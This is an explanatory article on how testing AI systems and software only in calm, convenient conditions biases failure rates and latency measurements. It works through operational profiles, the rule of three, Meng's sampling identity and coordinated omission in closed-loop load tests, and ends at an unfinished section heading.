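# How convenient test conditions hide AI failures under load and stress

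## What test conditions are and how convenience chooses them

Every test of an AI system happens in a setting. Someone picks a machine, an hour, a network connection and a set of tools, and then measures how well the system does a task. A test condition is anything about that setting, other than the task itself, that can change the result: the time of day, the traffic on the servers, the hardware, the weather, the state of the tools. Engineers mostly test AI systems in conditions that suit the engineers. Some failures appear only in other conditions, such as a crowded server, a broken tool or a dark road, and a system can then score well in tests and do badly in use. (Software testers often use the phrase differently. In imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary for the trade, a test condition is a feature of the software that a test can check, such as a function or a transaction.)

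Someone buying a used car usually drives it on a dry Saturday morning, on quiet roads near the seller's house, after the seller has warmed up the engine. The task is driving, and the dry road, light traffic and warm engine are the test conditions. The seller hasn't tricked the buyer, but the buyer learns nothing about how the car starts on a freezing morning or climbs a hill with five people in it, and repeating the same drive ten times wouldn't change that. The buyer has used convenience sampling, which means testing whatever is easiest to reach instead of selecting cases by a stated rule.

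AI researchers often choose test questions for convenience. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Researchers took all the questions for 12.3 percent of the benchmarks from readily available datasets, and some of the questions for another 27 percent. One example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model performs on large numbers. The review gives no figure for how often researchers chose hours, servers or hardware for convenience.

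Load is the amount of work that reaches a system in a given time, such as the number of requests per second. A stressed condition is one in which load, scarce resources, faults or a harsh environment push a system away from its usual operation.

Many newer AI systems are agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating software. An agent works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, limits and instructions. Some engineers call this a scaffold. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The harness is therefore a test condition, and its effect can be large. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5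 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Five kinds of stress

High volume is the most familiar kind. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, defines several tests for it in its *Foundation Level Syllabus* (2018). Load testing raises the work to levels that designers realistically expect, and stress testing goes to those limits or past them. Spike testing sends sudden bursts and checks that the system settles down afterwards. The syllabus gives ticket sales for a major sporting event as an example of a burst that can bring a system down. Endurance testing runs long enough to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as a program never releasing the memory it has used.

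Even with few users, a system may have too little memory, computing capacity or bandwidth for a single large job. Agents that write and run programs can have this problem, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that resource limits alone can change their scores.

A third kind of stress comes from failing dependencies, the other services and tools that a system relies on. At the streaming company Netflix, one service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it breaks, viewers should lose only their place and still be able to watch. Engineers try to ensure this with timeouts (stop waiting after a set period), retries (ask another server) and fallbacks (use a sensible default). Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automating chaos experiments in production* that this emergency code runs much less often than the ordinary code, so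 engineers have less reason to trust it. An AI agent whose search tool starts returning errors also depends on behaviour that is rarely used.

Harsh conditions can also be physical, such as heat, rain, dust or darkness. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested pedestrian-braking systems on eight small SUVs in full darkness. These systems detect a person ahead and brake if the driver does not. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that performance generally fell enough to move a vehicle from the top grade to the middle one with high beams, and to the lowest of the three with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that used only radar, which does not need light. It did about as well in the dark as by day, though its daytime result was the worst of the eight.

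Pressure can also build up within the task, even when every server is idle and every tool works. A session grows long, a deadline in the instructions gets close, or the text so far nears the context limit, the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too soon as it neared that limit. The engineers changed the harness to reset the context. A test made only of short tasks would never have brought the model near the limit.

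Several of these stresses often arrive together because they share a cause. A rush of users fills the queues, the full queues use up memory and slow a service down, and everything that depends on the service starts to time out. ISTQB lists undersized queues and overly short timeouts among the reasons error handling fails under heavy load. A city-wide power cut, like the one that stranded driverless taxis in San Francisco, can put out the traffic lights and snarl traffic at the same time. Two independent stresses that each occur 1 percent of the time coincide 0.01 percent of the time, but if one event causes both, they can coincide nearly 1 percent of the time, almost a hundred times as often. A test plan that applies one stress at a time will miss failures that occur only when two coincide.

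### How convenience gets in

Nobody has to cheat for stressed conditions to drop out of a test plan. The reasons are mostly respectable, and some are good engineering.

Netflix deliberately breaks parts of its live service to see whether the rest holds up. Basiri and colleagues ran these experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, so that engineers would be at their desks if something went wrong. They also barred experiments during a failover, when Netflix moves traffic out of a troubled region into two others, so the tests missed periods when two regions were carrying the work of three. An older Netflix tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down servers at random, and the sample settings in Netflix's *Configuration file format* confine it to weekdays between nine and three, Los Angeles time. That window includes early evening in Paris, but it leaves out American evenings and most of the weekend.

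Other conditions are too dangerous for testers to create. They cannot ask a person to step in front of a moving car to find out whether it brakes. For its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove cars at a dummy pedestrian on a closed course, by day and by night, always at 25 miles per hour. IIHS studied police reports of crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years and found that pedestrian braking had made no difference on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. A test at 25 miles per hour cannot show whether newer cars do better on those roads.

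When testers cut costs, they usually make a test smaller before they distort it. Epoch AI compared companies that sell access to the same openly available models, and averaged four runs per model instead of the usual eight to 32 "for cost reasons". Using fewer runs made the results less precise but left out no test conditions. Cutting costs does more damage when the stressed condition is the expensive part of the test. A full-sized copy of a live system, with enough simulated users to overload it, costs far more than a small one. ISTQB tells testers that tests must be affordable and that a partial system will do if it represents the real one.

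The same syllabus requires tests to be reproducible, meaning that a repeat on an unchanged system should give statistically identical results within a stated tolerance. It also warns that faults caused by simultaneous actions, such as large numbers of users logging in at once, are notoriously hard to reproduce. A crowd of human testers with different phones and laptops may well find such a fault, but the load they create is less precise and less repeatable than a script's. A team that keeps only its repeatable tests will therefore keep the script and drop the human testers.

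Default settings determine some test conditions, and testers may never notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a widely used program for testing language models. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, when a call to a model fails with a recoverable error, such as exceeding the provider's cap on requests, Inspect by default retries indefinitely, with waits that start at three seconds and reach 25 minutes by the tenth request. A human customer would have given up long before then. Unless the tester sets a time limit, an overloaded server makes the run longer but doesn't change the score. One of the available limits excludes time spent waiting on rate limits and shared machines.

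Discarded runs have a similar effect. Inspect normally stops when a test item ends in an error, but a tester can choose to tolerate errors in, say, 10 percent of items, and the program then warns the tester and leaves those items unscored. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* also gives an example of how to rerun a failed test with fewer simultaneous connections, in case too many connections caused the failure. The advice is practical, but it replaces a result from a busy condition with one from a calm condition. Epoch AI cites a case in which OpenAI reported scores for its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems are 4.6 percent of the set, so they could shift a score by at most 4.6 points, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

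Deadlines push stress tests to the end of the schedule and sometimes past it. HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013. The day before, contractors could get one test environment up to 1,100 users before responses became too slow, according to a testing bulletin published by the House Oversight Committee. They planned to reach as many as 10,000 simultaneous users "in the next few days", after the site had opened to the public. *HealthCare.gov*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), records that outages began at once. The site also had technical malfunctions, so load may not explain all the problems. Testing in a hurry can also make a system look worse than it is. Independent testers want to test new models as soon as they can, but Epoch AI found that companies serve newly released models less reliably than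 established ones.

### Noise, bias and control

A test result may differ from what happens in use, or from another test's result, because of random noise, bias from omitted conditions, or a deliberate choice to hold conditions fixed. Each of these causes has a different remedy.

Random noise is unintended variation between runs. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but repeats with the same set-up varied within about that range too, so the differences gave no good evidence that the prompt mattered. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so four runs halve it and sixteen quarter it. Anthropic warns that if five runs crash because they share a machine with too little memory, they are no longer independent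 measurements of the agent.

Bias from omitted conditions does not shrink this way. Starting in 2019, IIHS required a good grade in its daylight pedestrian-braking test for its main safety awards. Carmakers responded, and two years later nearly nine in ten new models that it tested had the feature. The institute then examined nearly 1,500 real crashes and found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. In a smaller group of nearly 650 crashes with detailed records, the reduction was 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent under artificial light. There was no difference on unlit roads at night, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

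A thousand more daylight tests would have made the daylight grade very precise but given no information about performance in the dark. The size of such a bias depends on how much real use falls in the missing conditions and how much worse the system does there, and testing in those conditions is the way to correct it. IIHS began to develop a night test. Cars have since improved. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that the systems it tested avoided 60 percent of night-time impacts, up from none in similar tests in 2019, although results varied widely between models. A steady score is weak reassurance, because a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while systematically leaving out part of what it should cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model tests fail, observes.

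Whether a condition adds noise or bias can depend only on when the tests are run. Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but the company calls this anecdotal and has not measured it. If the effect is real, a tester who spreads runs over many hours and days turns it into noise, which averages out. A tester who starts every run at midnight, when the machines are free, gets very consistent results that are all biased in the same direction.

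Holding conditions fixed can still be the right choice. Someone who wants to know which of two models writes better code should give both the same hardware, harness and time, and start each attempt from a clean environment. Anthropic recommends identical hardware because a difference in machines could otherwise change which model scores higher. The result then describes the models only under those conditions. Epoch AI has treated errors from model providers in two ways, depending on what it wanted to measure. Its comparison of providers was partly a test of reliability, so it counted an answer as wrong if it still failed after three retries. Its public table of model scores is meant to measure the models themselves, so it resolves nearly all such errors before reporting a number. Both policies are sound, and the public score misleads only if someone reads it as a forecast of how the model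 will serve customers when demand is high.

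## How leaving out stressed conditions biases a failure rate

The bias from a missing condition has an exact size, and finding it takes only multiplication and addition. In real use a system meets a mix of conditions and fails at some rate in each. Its true failure rate is the average of those rates, with each condition counting in proportion to its share of use:

true failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

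Software engineers call the list of conditions, with the share of use in each, an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this sum from the testing of safety software and applies it to language models. Two people can therefore face different failure rates with the same program, because one of them runs into the troublesome inputs more often.

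A test also produces a weighted average, but its weights are shares of test runs. If there are only two conditions, normal and stressed, subtracting the true rate from the test's rate leaves a short formula:

bias = (share of stress in the test − share of stress in use) × (failure rate under stress − normal failure rate)

Suppose 2 percent of a system's requests arrive under stress. The system fails on 0.1 percent of requests in normal conditions and on 20 percent under stress. Its true failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.498 percent, or about one request in 200. A team that tests only in normal conditions will find a rate of 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. The formula gives the difference as (0 − 0.02) × (20 − 0.1) = −0.398 percentage points. About four in five of the failures that users meet happen under stress, so the team's tests miss them.

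More runs under calm conditions do not correct the bias. With 10,000 calm runs, the team's 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 0.04 to 0.16 percent. With a million, it would be 0.094 to 0.106 percent. The interval narrows around 0.1 percent, but the true rate is outside both intervals.

The bias can also go the other way, as happens when testers go looking for trouble:

| Share of test runs under stress | Failure rate in the test | Bias, in percentage points |
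|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | −0.398 |
| 1% | 0.299% | −0.199 |
| 2% (same as in use) | 0.498% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.090% | +1.592 |
| 50% | 10.050% | +9.552 |

A team that does half its runs under stress will probably learn the most about what breaks, but its raw failure rate is twenty times too high. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Testers can also estimate that rate from fault-finding runs by reweighting the results to match real use.

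Leaving out stressed conditions distorts a failure rate proportionally more when the system is reliable the rest of the time. If the system in the example failed on 5 percent of normal requests instead of 0.1 percent, its true failure rate would be 5.3 percent, and a test run only in calm conditions would understate it by 0.3 percentage points. The same omission makes the system that fails on 0.1 percent of normal requests look five times better than it is. As systems improve in ordinary conditions, the omitted conditions account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

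Rare conditions don't always deserve attention, though. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

The same arithmetic applies to kinds of task. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asks four easier questions for every harder one would see about 84 percent answered correctly, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 62 percent.

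### When a test finds no failures

Testers often see no failures, in which case the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30.

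*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is big enough to test for harms that occur 1 percent of the time, because 299 prompts with no harmful answer keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5 percent. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the rule of three requires 300,000 trials with no harmful answer.

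The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for the conditions the trials came from. In the running example, a team that makes 1,000 calm runs has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures. The rule then gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, below the true rate of 0.498 percent. If the team had drawn its 1,000 runs at random from all use, its chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 percent. Kaur therefore lists a large enough sample and a representative one as separate requirements.

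A team with no information about the stressed 2 percent has to allow that every request there could fail. Its upper limit on the overall failure rate is then 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 100, or about 2.3 percent. The untested part contributes 2 percentage points of that, so more calm runs can't bring the limit below 2 percent.

Even a representative sample may contain too few stressed runs to estimate the failure rate under stress precisely. If 2 percent of use is stressed, 3,000 runs drawn at random would include about 60 stressed runs. If none of the 3,000 failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1 percent overall (3/3,000) but 5 percent under stress (3/60). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. To lower the limit for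 stress to 0.1 percent, the team would need 3,000 stressed runs without a failure, which would mean drawing about 150,000 runs at random.

### The error of a sample that nobody drew at random

The two-condition formula requires someone to have named the missing condition. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a more general expression that needs no list of conditions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average, however the sample came about, is exactly the product of three factors:

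sample average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Suppose a company has logged a million requests (N), with the same mix of normal and stressed use as before, and its engineers check 100,000 of them (n), all from calm hours.

- ρ is the correlation, across all million requests, between whether the engineers checked a request and whether it failed. It is zero if the choice had nothing to do with failure. Here it is about −0.019, because most of the failures are in hours that the engineers skipped.
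- The square root depends on how much of the whole they checked. It is 3 here, and would fall to zero if they checked everything.
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, a measure of how much requests differ. If every request succeeded it would be zero, and one request would be enough to learn the rate. Here it is about 0.07.

The product is about −0.004, which is the 0.398 percentage points from before, apart from rounding.

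A correlation of −0.019 is small, but it is most of the way to the worst possible case. Meng also shows that yes-or-no outcomes confine ρ to a narrow range when one answer is rare. In this example, ρ could not go below −0.024 even if the engineers had missed every failure.

Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically be about as wrong. For the 100,000 calm requests, that size is about 313. Checking another 100,000 calm requests would lower the square root from 3 to 2 but strengthen ρ from −0.019 to −0.028, so the error and the effective sample size would stay the same.

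Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example. Data from a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who ignored the correlation would put a tiny margin of error around the wrong number, and the margin would shrink as more answers came in.

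The engineers can't calculate ρ from the requests they checked because it also depends on how the unchecked ones turned out, so they need outside data. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) estimates ρ for COVID-19 surveys by comparing them with benchmark data, and warns that the benchmark may contain errors too. After launch, a software team could similarly compare its test results with the failures in its live logs.

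The identity also assumes that every recorded outcome is correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had used the identity to criticise vaccination surveys, objects that it leaves out every source of survey error except biased sampling. In an AI test, a grader that marks wrong answers as right would add error even if the sample were perfectly random.

### Sampling by the clock and sampling by demand

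"Share of use" can mean a share of hours or a share of requests, and the two differ under load. Suppose the stressed condition is the busiest half hour of each day, which is about 2 percent of the time. If requests arrive five times as fast in that half hour, it accounts for nearly 10 percent of them. With the same failure rates as before, a monitoring program that sends one request every minute, day and night, will measure a failure rate of 0.51 percent, while users will experience a rate of 2.0 percent.

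Wolff proved in 1982, in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, that when customers arrive independently at a constant average rate, the share of them who find a system busy equals the share of time it is busy. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* extends the result to other patterns of arrival, as long as the arrival rate at any moment does not depend on the state of the system. A rush breaks that condition, because the crowd that raises the arrival rate also fills the queue. *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* points out that if customers come in rare, heavy bursts, most of them can meet a long queue even though the system is usually empty.

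Companies face the same choice when they report availability, which can mean the share of time a service is up or the share of requests that succeed. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, explains that a target of 99.99 percent allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year if measured by time, or 250 errors a day if measured by requests in a service that handles 2.5 million a day. Google generally counts requests, since some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. If peak traffic is five times the normal level, a complete failure lasting 52 minutes at the peak fails as many requests as one lasting more than four hours at normal traffic.

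Counting requests can also bias a success rate. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) found that the most active users of Google's office software were about 1,000 times as active as the least active, so a simple count mostly reflects heavy users. During an outage, many people give up and only check occasionally, which makes the outage seem smaller. Suppose a service works for three hours and is down for three, and users send 100 requests an hour while it works but 10 an hour while it is down. The success rate is 91 percent, even though the service was down half the time. Automatic programs that retry repeatedly can make an outage seem larger.

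Artificial requests sent at regular intervals avoid these distortions, but despite years of effort the Google engineers could not make them resemble real work. They settled on measuring, for each user, the time between a failed request and the next successful one. They left out long periods of inactivity, so the measure counts only the minutes when somebody was trying to use the service.

### Failures with a common cause

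Both the rule of three and the usual margins of error assume independent trials, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Stress tends to violate this assumption. When a server is overloaded, every request that reaches it is more likely to fail, so a thousand such failures may be evidence of only one overload.

Suppose the stressed 2 percent comes as whole days, about seven a year, with equal traffic every day. A tester picks one day at random and makes 2,000 runs. The measured failure rate will be near 0.1 percent on 98 percent of days and near 20 percent on the rest. The average over many testers is correct, so the method is unbiased. But any single tester gets a badly wrong answer, with a margin of error far too small, because all 2,000 runs come from one day. Applying the rule of three again, to days instead of runs, the tester needs about 150 random days to have a 95 percent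 chance of including at least one stressed day.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, ran into this problem in a small experiment. They asked three language models to list the hazard statements in official chemical records for nine substances, with ten attempts per substance for each model. They dropped three of the 270 calls because of persistent server errors, which a user would have experienced as failures. The other 267 calls were far from independent, and the researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. All seven mistakes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from a single substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of calls, the upper end of the estimated range for the best model's failure rate, that of GPT-5-mini, rose from 3.6 to 33.5 percent.

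Shared causes of failure also make backups less effective. Suppose three models each fail on 1 percent of requests and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, at least two models fail together on about 0.03 percent of requests. If a tenth of each model's failures come from something all three share, such as an overloaded network, that rises to about 0.12 percent, four times as high. Tunctürk and colleagues include a shared cause in their model. It made little difference in their own system because their best model hardly ever failed, and so had few failures in common with the others. If a shared cause appears only under load, testing the backup system only in calm conditions will miss it.

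### When leaving a condition out does no harm

The bias is zero if either bracket in the two-condition formula is zero, for example because the failure rate is the same with and without the stress. This was nearly true of the radar-only Volkswagen, but IIHS knew that only because it had tested the car in the dark.

A condition may also be too rare to matter to the average. Even if a system always fails under a condition that makes up 0.01 percent of use, leaving that condition out lowers the measured failure rate by no more than 0.01 percentage points. That difference is negligible for a chatbot that gets one answer in 50 wrong. It can matter for a system whose rare failures injure people, because a fatal error and a clumsy sentence count equally in an average failure rate. Zhao recommends setting separate limits for failures of different severity.

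Comparing two systems is safer than estimating the failure rate of either one, because the bias cancels if stress raises both rates by the same amount. Otherwise the ranking can reverse. A rival to the system in the example might fail on 0.2 percent of normal requests but only 2 percent of stressed ones. A test without stressed requests would show the rival failing twice as often, yet its true failure rate of 0.236 percent is less than half of the other system's 0.498 percent.

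Finally, testers can limit the claim to what they tested. In the running example, "This system fails on 0.1 percent of requests in calm conditions" is true however the system performs under stress. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the tested domain as part of the claim and gives automated driving as an example, where developers state the places, roads and weather a system is meant for. Zhao sketches such a claim for a customer-support model. It specifies the customers, the version of the service and the task, which is one conversation about a disputed bill, and requires 95 percent confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations. By the rule of three, about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if the testers drew them from the same mix of conditions those customers meet. *Reliability Engineering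 for AI Systems* (2026) states that the result holds only as long as the conditions stay materially the same, so a service that doubles its traffic may need a new test even if nobody has changed the model.

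## Load tests of software and the delays they fail to record

Doubling a service's traffic can make its users wait far more than twice as long, because requests queue. Take a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Its service time is how long it works on a request. The response time, or latency, is how long the sender waits, including any time in the queue. Utilisation is the share of time that the server is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, most need little work, a few need a lot, and

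mean response time = mean service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The mean response time is therefore 2 service times at 50 percent utilisation, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. If traffic doubles and utilisation rises from 45 to 90 percent, users wait five and a half times as long.

The formula takes three steps to derive. A new request waits while the server handles every request ahead of it and is then served itself, so its response time is, on average, one service time plus one more for each request already there. (In this model, a request already being served still needs a full service time on average, however long the server has worked on it.) By Little's law, the average number of requests there equals the arrival rate times the mean response time. The arrival rate times the service time is the utilisation, so response time = service time + utilisation × response time, which rearranges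 to the formula.

Engineers who test only at low load cannot predict response times at high load by extending a straight line. Suppose they measure 1.1 service times at 10 percent utilisation and 2 at 50 percent. A line through those points predicts about 2.9 at 90 percent and 3.1 at 99 percent, but the formula gives 10 and 100. When a server is at 90 percent, 10 percent more traffic brings it to 99 percent and makes the average response time ten times as long. Past 100 percent, the response time keeps growing. If 110 requests a second reach a server that can finish 100, the queue grows by 10 every second. After ten minutes, a new request has 6,000 others ahead of it and waits a minute.

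Real requests often vary more in how long they take to serve than the simple model assumes, and short ones get stuck behind long ones. Queueing theorists measure this variation by dividing the variance of the service times by the square of their mean, which gives 1 in the simple model. At 90 percent utilisation, raising this ratio to 8 lengthens the mean response time from 10 times the mean service time to 41.5 times.

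Averages also hide the worst delays. Tail latency is the delay for the slowest small share of requests, and engineers usually report it as a percentile. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 percent of requests finish. In the simple model it is 4.6 times the mean, or 46 service times at 90 percent utilisation. Users get slow responses more often than the percentages suggest. In the talk *How NOT to Measure Latency*, Tene (2015), a co-founder of the software company Azul Systems, considers people who load five web pages with 40 items each. About 18 percent of them will get at least one response slower than the 99.9th percentile. An agent that makes 200 calls to a service has the same odds if slow responses occur independently.

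### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

Engineers measure server delays with a load generator, a program that sends requests in place of real users. In a closed-loop test, the generator sends a new request only after the server has answered an earlier one. In an open-loop test, it sends requests on a schedule, whether or not the server has answered earlier ones.

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) surveyed the load generators that researchers used for web systems and found that most were closed-loop. The documentation often did not say which design a tool used, so researchers got whichever one came with it. Closed-loop programs are also easier to write, since they send a request, wait for the answer, record the time and repeat.

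Suppose a server takes 10 milliseconds to handle each request, and an engineer wants to send it 10 requests a second for 100 seconds. Halfway through, the server stalls for 5 seconds. A closed-loop generator with a single simulated user has one request waiting when the stall begins, and it sends no more until that request is answered. An open-loop generator keeps to its schedule, so it sends 50 requests during the stall, and another six join the queue before the server clears it.

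| | Closed-loop | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Requests recorded | 950 | 1,000 |
| Responses slower than 10 milliseconds | 1 | 56 |
| Mean response time | 15 milliseconds | 151 milliseconds |
| 99th percentile | 10 milliseconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Slowest response | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |

Both columns describe the same server and stall, but their 99th percentiles differ by a factor of about 400. Only the maximum response time is the same in both, which is one reason Tene urges engineers always to report it.

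Tene named this error coordinated omission. The load generator stops sending requests while the system is stalled, so it fails to record the delays. This is a form of the biased sampling that Meng's formula describes, because whether the generator sends a request depends on how slow the system is at that moment.

A closed-loop test can report service time as if it were response time. High Scalability's *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, a written summary of Tene's talk, illustrates the difference with a coffee shop, where service time starts at the counter and response time includes the wait in line. Someone who times customers only from the counter will get the same result whether three people are in line or thirty.

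Some generators catch up after a stall by sending the missed requests in a burst. If they time each request from the moment it is sent, they record dozens of fast results in place of the slow ones, which Tene calls "cheating twice".

The error can also lead engineers to prefer the worse of two systems. Tene describes a system that answers 100 requests a second, in 1 millisecond each, for 100 seconds and then freezes for 100 seconds. A closed-loop test puts the 99.99th percentile response time at 1 millisecond, although the true figure is about 100 seconds. If the engineers improve the system so that it answers each request in 5 milliseconds instead of freezing, the measured percentile rises to 5 milliseconds, and they may well undo the improvement.

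A stall also causes longer-lasting delays when the server is busier. Requests pile up during the stall, and afterwards the server can clear them only with the capacity that new requests leave free. From the start of the stall, the delays last for the length of the stall divided by (1 − utilisation). In the example above, the server was busy 10 percent of the time, so the delays from a 5-second stall lasted 5.6 seconds. At 90 percent utilisation, they would last 50 seconds, half the length of the test.

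### How large the error is in practice

Tene demonstrated the error on a working web server with *wrk2*, a load generator that Tene and Mike Barker adapted from an older program. *wrk2* times each response from when the request was scheduled to leave, so any wait before sending counts as delay. Tene sent 2,000 requests a second over 100 connections for 30 seconds and froze the server for 1.4 seconds during the run. The 99th percentile response time was 6 milliseconds when measured from the actual sending time and 1.27 seconds, about 200 times as long, when measured from the scheduled time. The two figures differed even in a run without a stall, at 5.4 and 10.5 milliseconds.

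Schroeder and colleagues compared closed-loop and open-loop tests on a wider range of systems. They tested a web server on a local network, the same kind of server with artificial internet delays and losses, and the database behind a model online bookshop. They also simulated an auction site, using the service times of 300,000 real jobs. Each comparison used the same mix of requests, and they kept the server equally busy by adjusting how long the closed-loop users paused between requests. At high load, response times were orders of magnitude longer in the open-loop tests. The gap was proportionally smaller with internet delays, which lengthen responses in both kinds of test, but it remained significant above 80 percent utilisation.

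The gap arises because a closed-loop test limits the queue. With 50 simulated users, no more than 50 requests can be in the system at once. Adding users narrows the gap only slowly. When request sizes were very uneven, Schroeder and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 users still gave much shorter response times than an open-loop test.

The kind of test also affected which improvements looked worthwhile. Above 70 percent utilisation, handling short requests first, rather than in order of arrival, cut the auction site's mean response time by more than a factor of ten in the open-loop simulation. It made little difference in the closed-loop simulation, so an engineer who relied on that result would probably have rejected a very effective change.

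Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), found a similar gap in a simpler simulation, described in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*. The simulated server usually takes about 0.1 milliseconds per request but takes 10 milliseconds for one request in 1,000, and it is busy 80 percent of the time. The 99th-percentile latency is below 1 millisecond with a single closed-loop user, who never has to queue, and over 25 milliseconds with open-loop arrivals. Brooker calls the example a little extreme but within the range of what happens in real systems.

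Engineers disagree about how well they can correct closed-loop results. The Yahoo! Cloud Serving Benchmark (YCSB), a closed-loop program, has become the usual speed test for NoSQL databases, which are designed for very large amounts of data. In 2015 its developers added a second set of figures, timed from when each request was due to be sent, as in *wrk2*. In *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking*, Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter (2017) checked these figures against an open-loop version of YCSB they had built.

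The researchers simulated a database that could handle 1,250 requests a second, sent it 1,000 a second, and stalled it for one second. YCSB's corrected latency figures were generally too high. In another experiment, with different database capacities, the 80th percentile was off by as much as 200 milliseconds. The researchers attribute this to YCSB holding back the overdue requests and then sending them as fast as it can. Real users would have sent those requests on time, and a database that can handle several at once could have started on them earlier.

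Friedrich and colleagues then tested a real database, Cassandra, and added a second machine to it during each run. At two-thirds of the maximum load, the corrected figures fell below the open-loop ones once YCSB used 96 or more threads (simulated users). The uncorrected, corrected and open-loop figures moved much further apart as the load rose towards the maximum. The researchers conclude that no later calculation can make up for the wrong kind of load.

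Tene corrects the times because many applications need one reply before they can send the next request on the same connection, which often rules out a fully open-loop generator. The remaining error depends on the server. In the 5-second example, the correction would be exact because the server handles one request at a time. The correction is less accurate for a database that handles many requests at once, but it still shows that a stall affected many requests.

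### When a closed-loop test is the right one

Some real workloads are closed loops. Suppose a company runs a nightly job in which 20 programs each send a document to a language model, wait for the summary and then send the next. If the model's server stalls for 5 seconds, only 20 requests are late, because no others are waiting. A test with 20 closed-loop users reproduces this, while an open-loop test would exaggerate the delay.

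Most websites fall between an open and a closed loop, because visitors arrive whenever they like but each one waits for a page before requesting another. Schroeder and colleagues suggest an open-loop test when visitors make about five requests or fewer on average, and a closed-loop test when they make about ten or more. By that rule, a chatbot whose users mostly ask two or three questions needs an open-loop test. A service for agents that each make 50 calls in a row may be closer to a closed loop.

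Operators can also make a system behave more like a closed loop by limiting how many requests are in progress or how fast new ones may arrive. According to Brooker, almost all stable systems in live use do this. The limit keeps the queue short, but the system refuses requests above it instead of making customers wait a long time. A test of such a system has to count the refusals, or it will again miss what happens to users at busy times.

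### Overloads that outlast their cause

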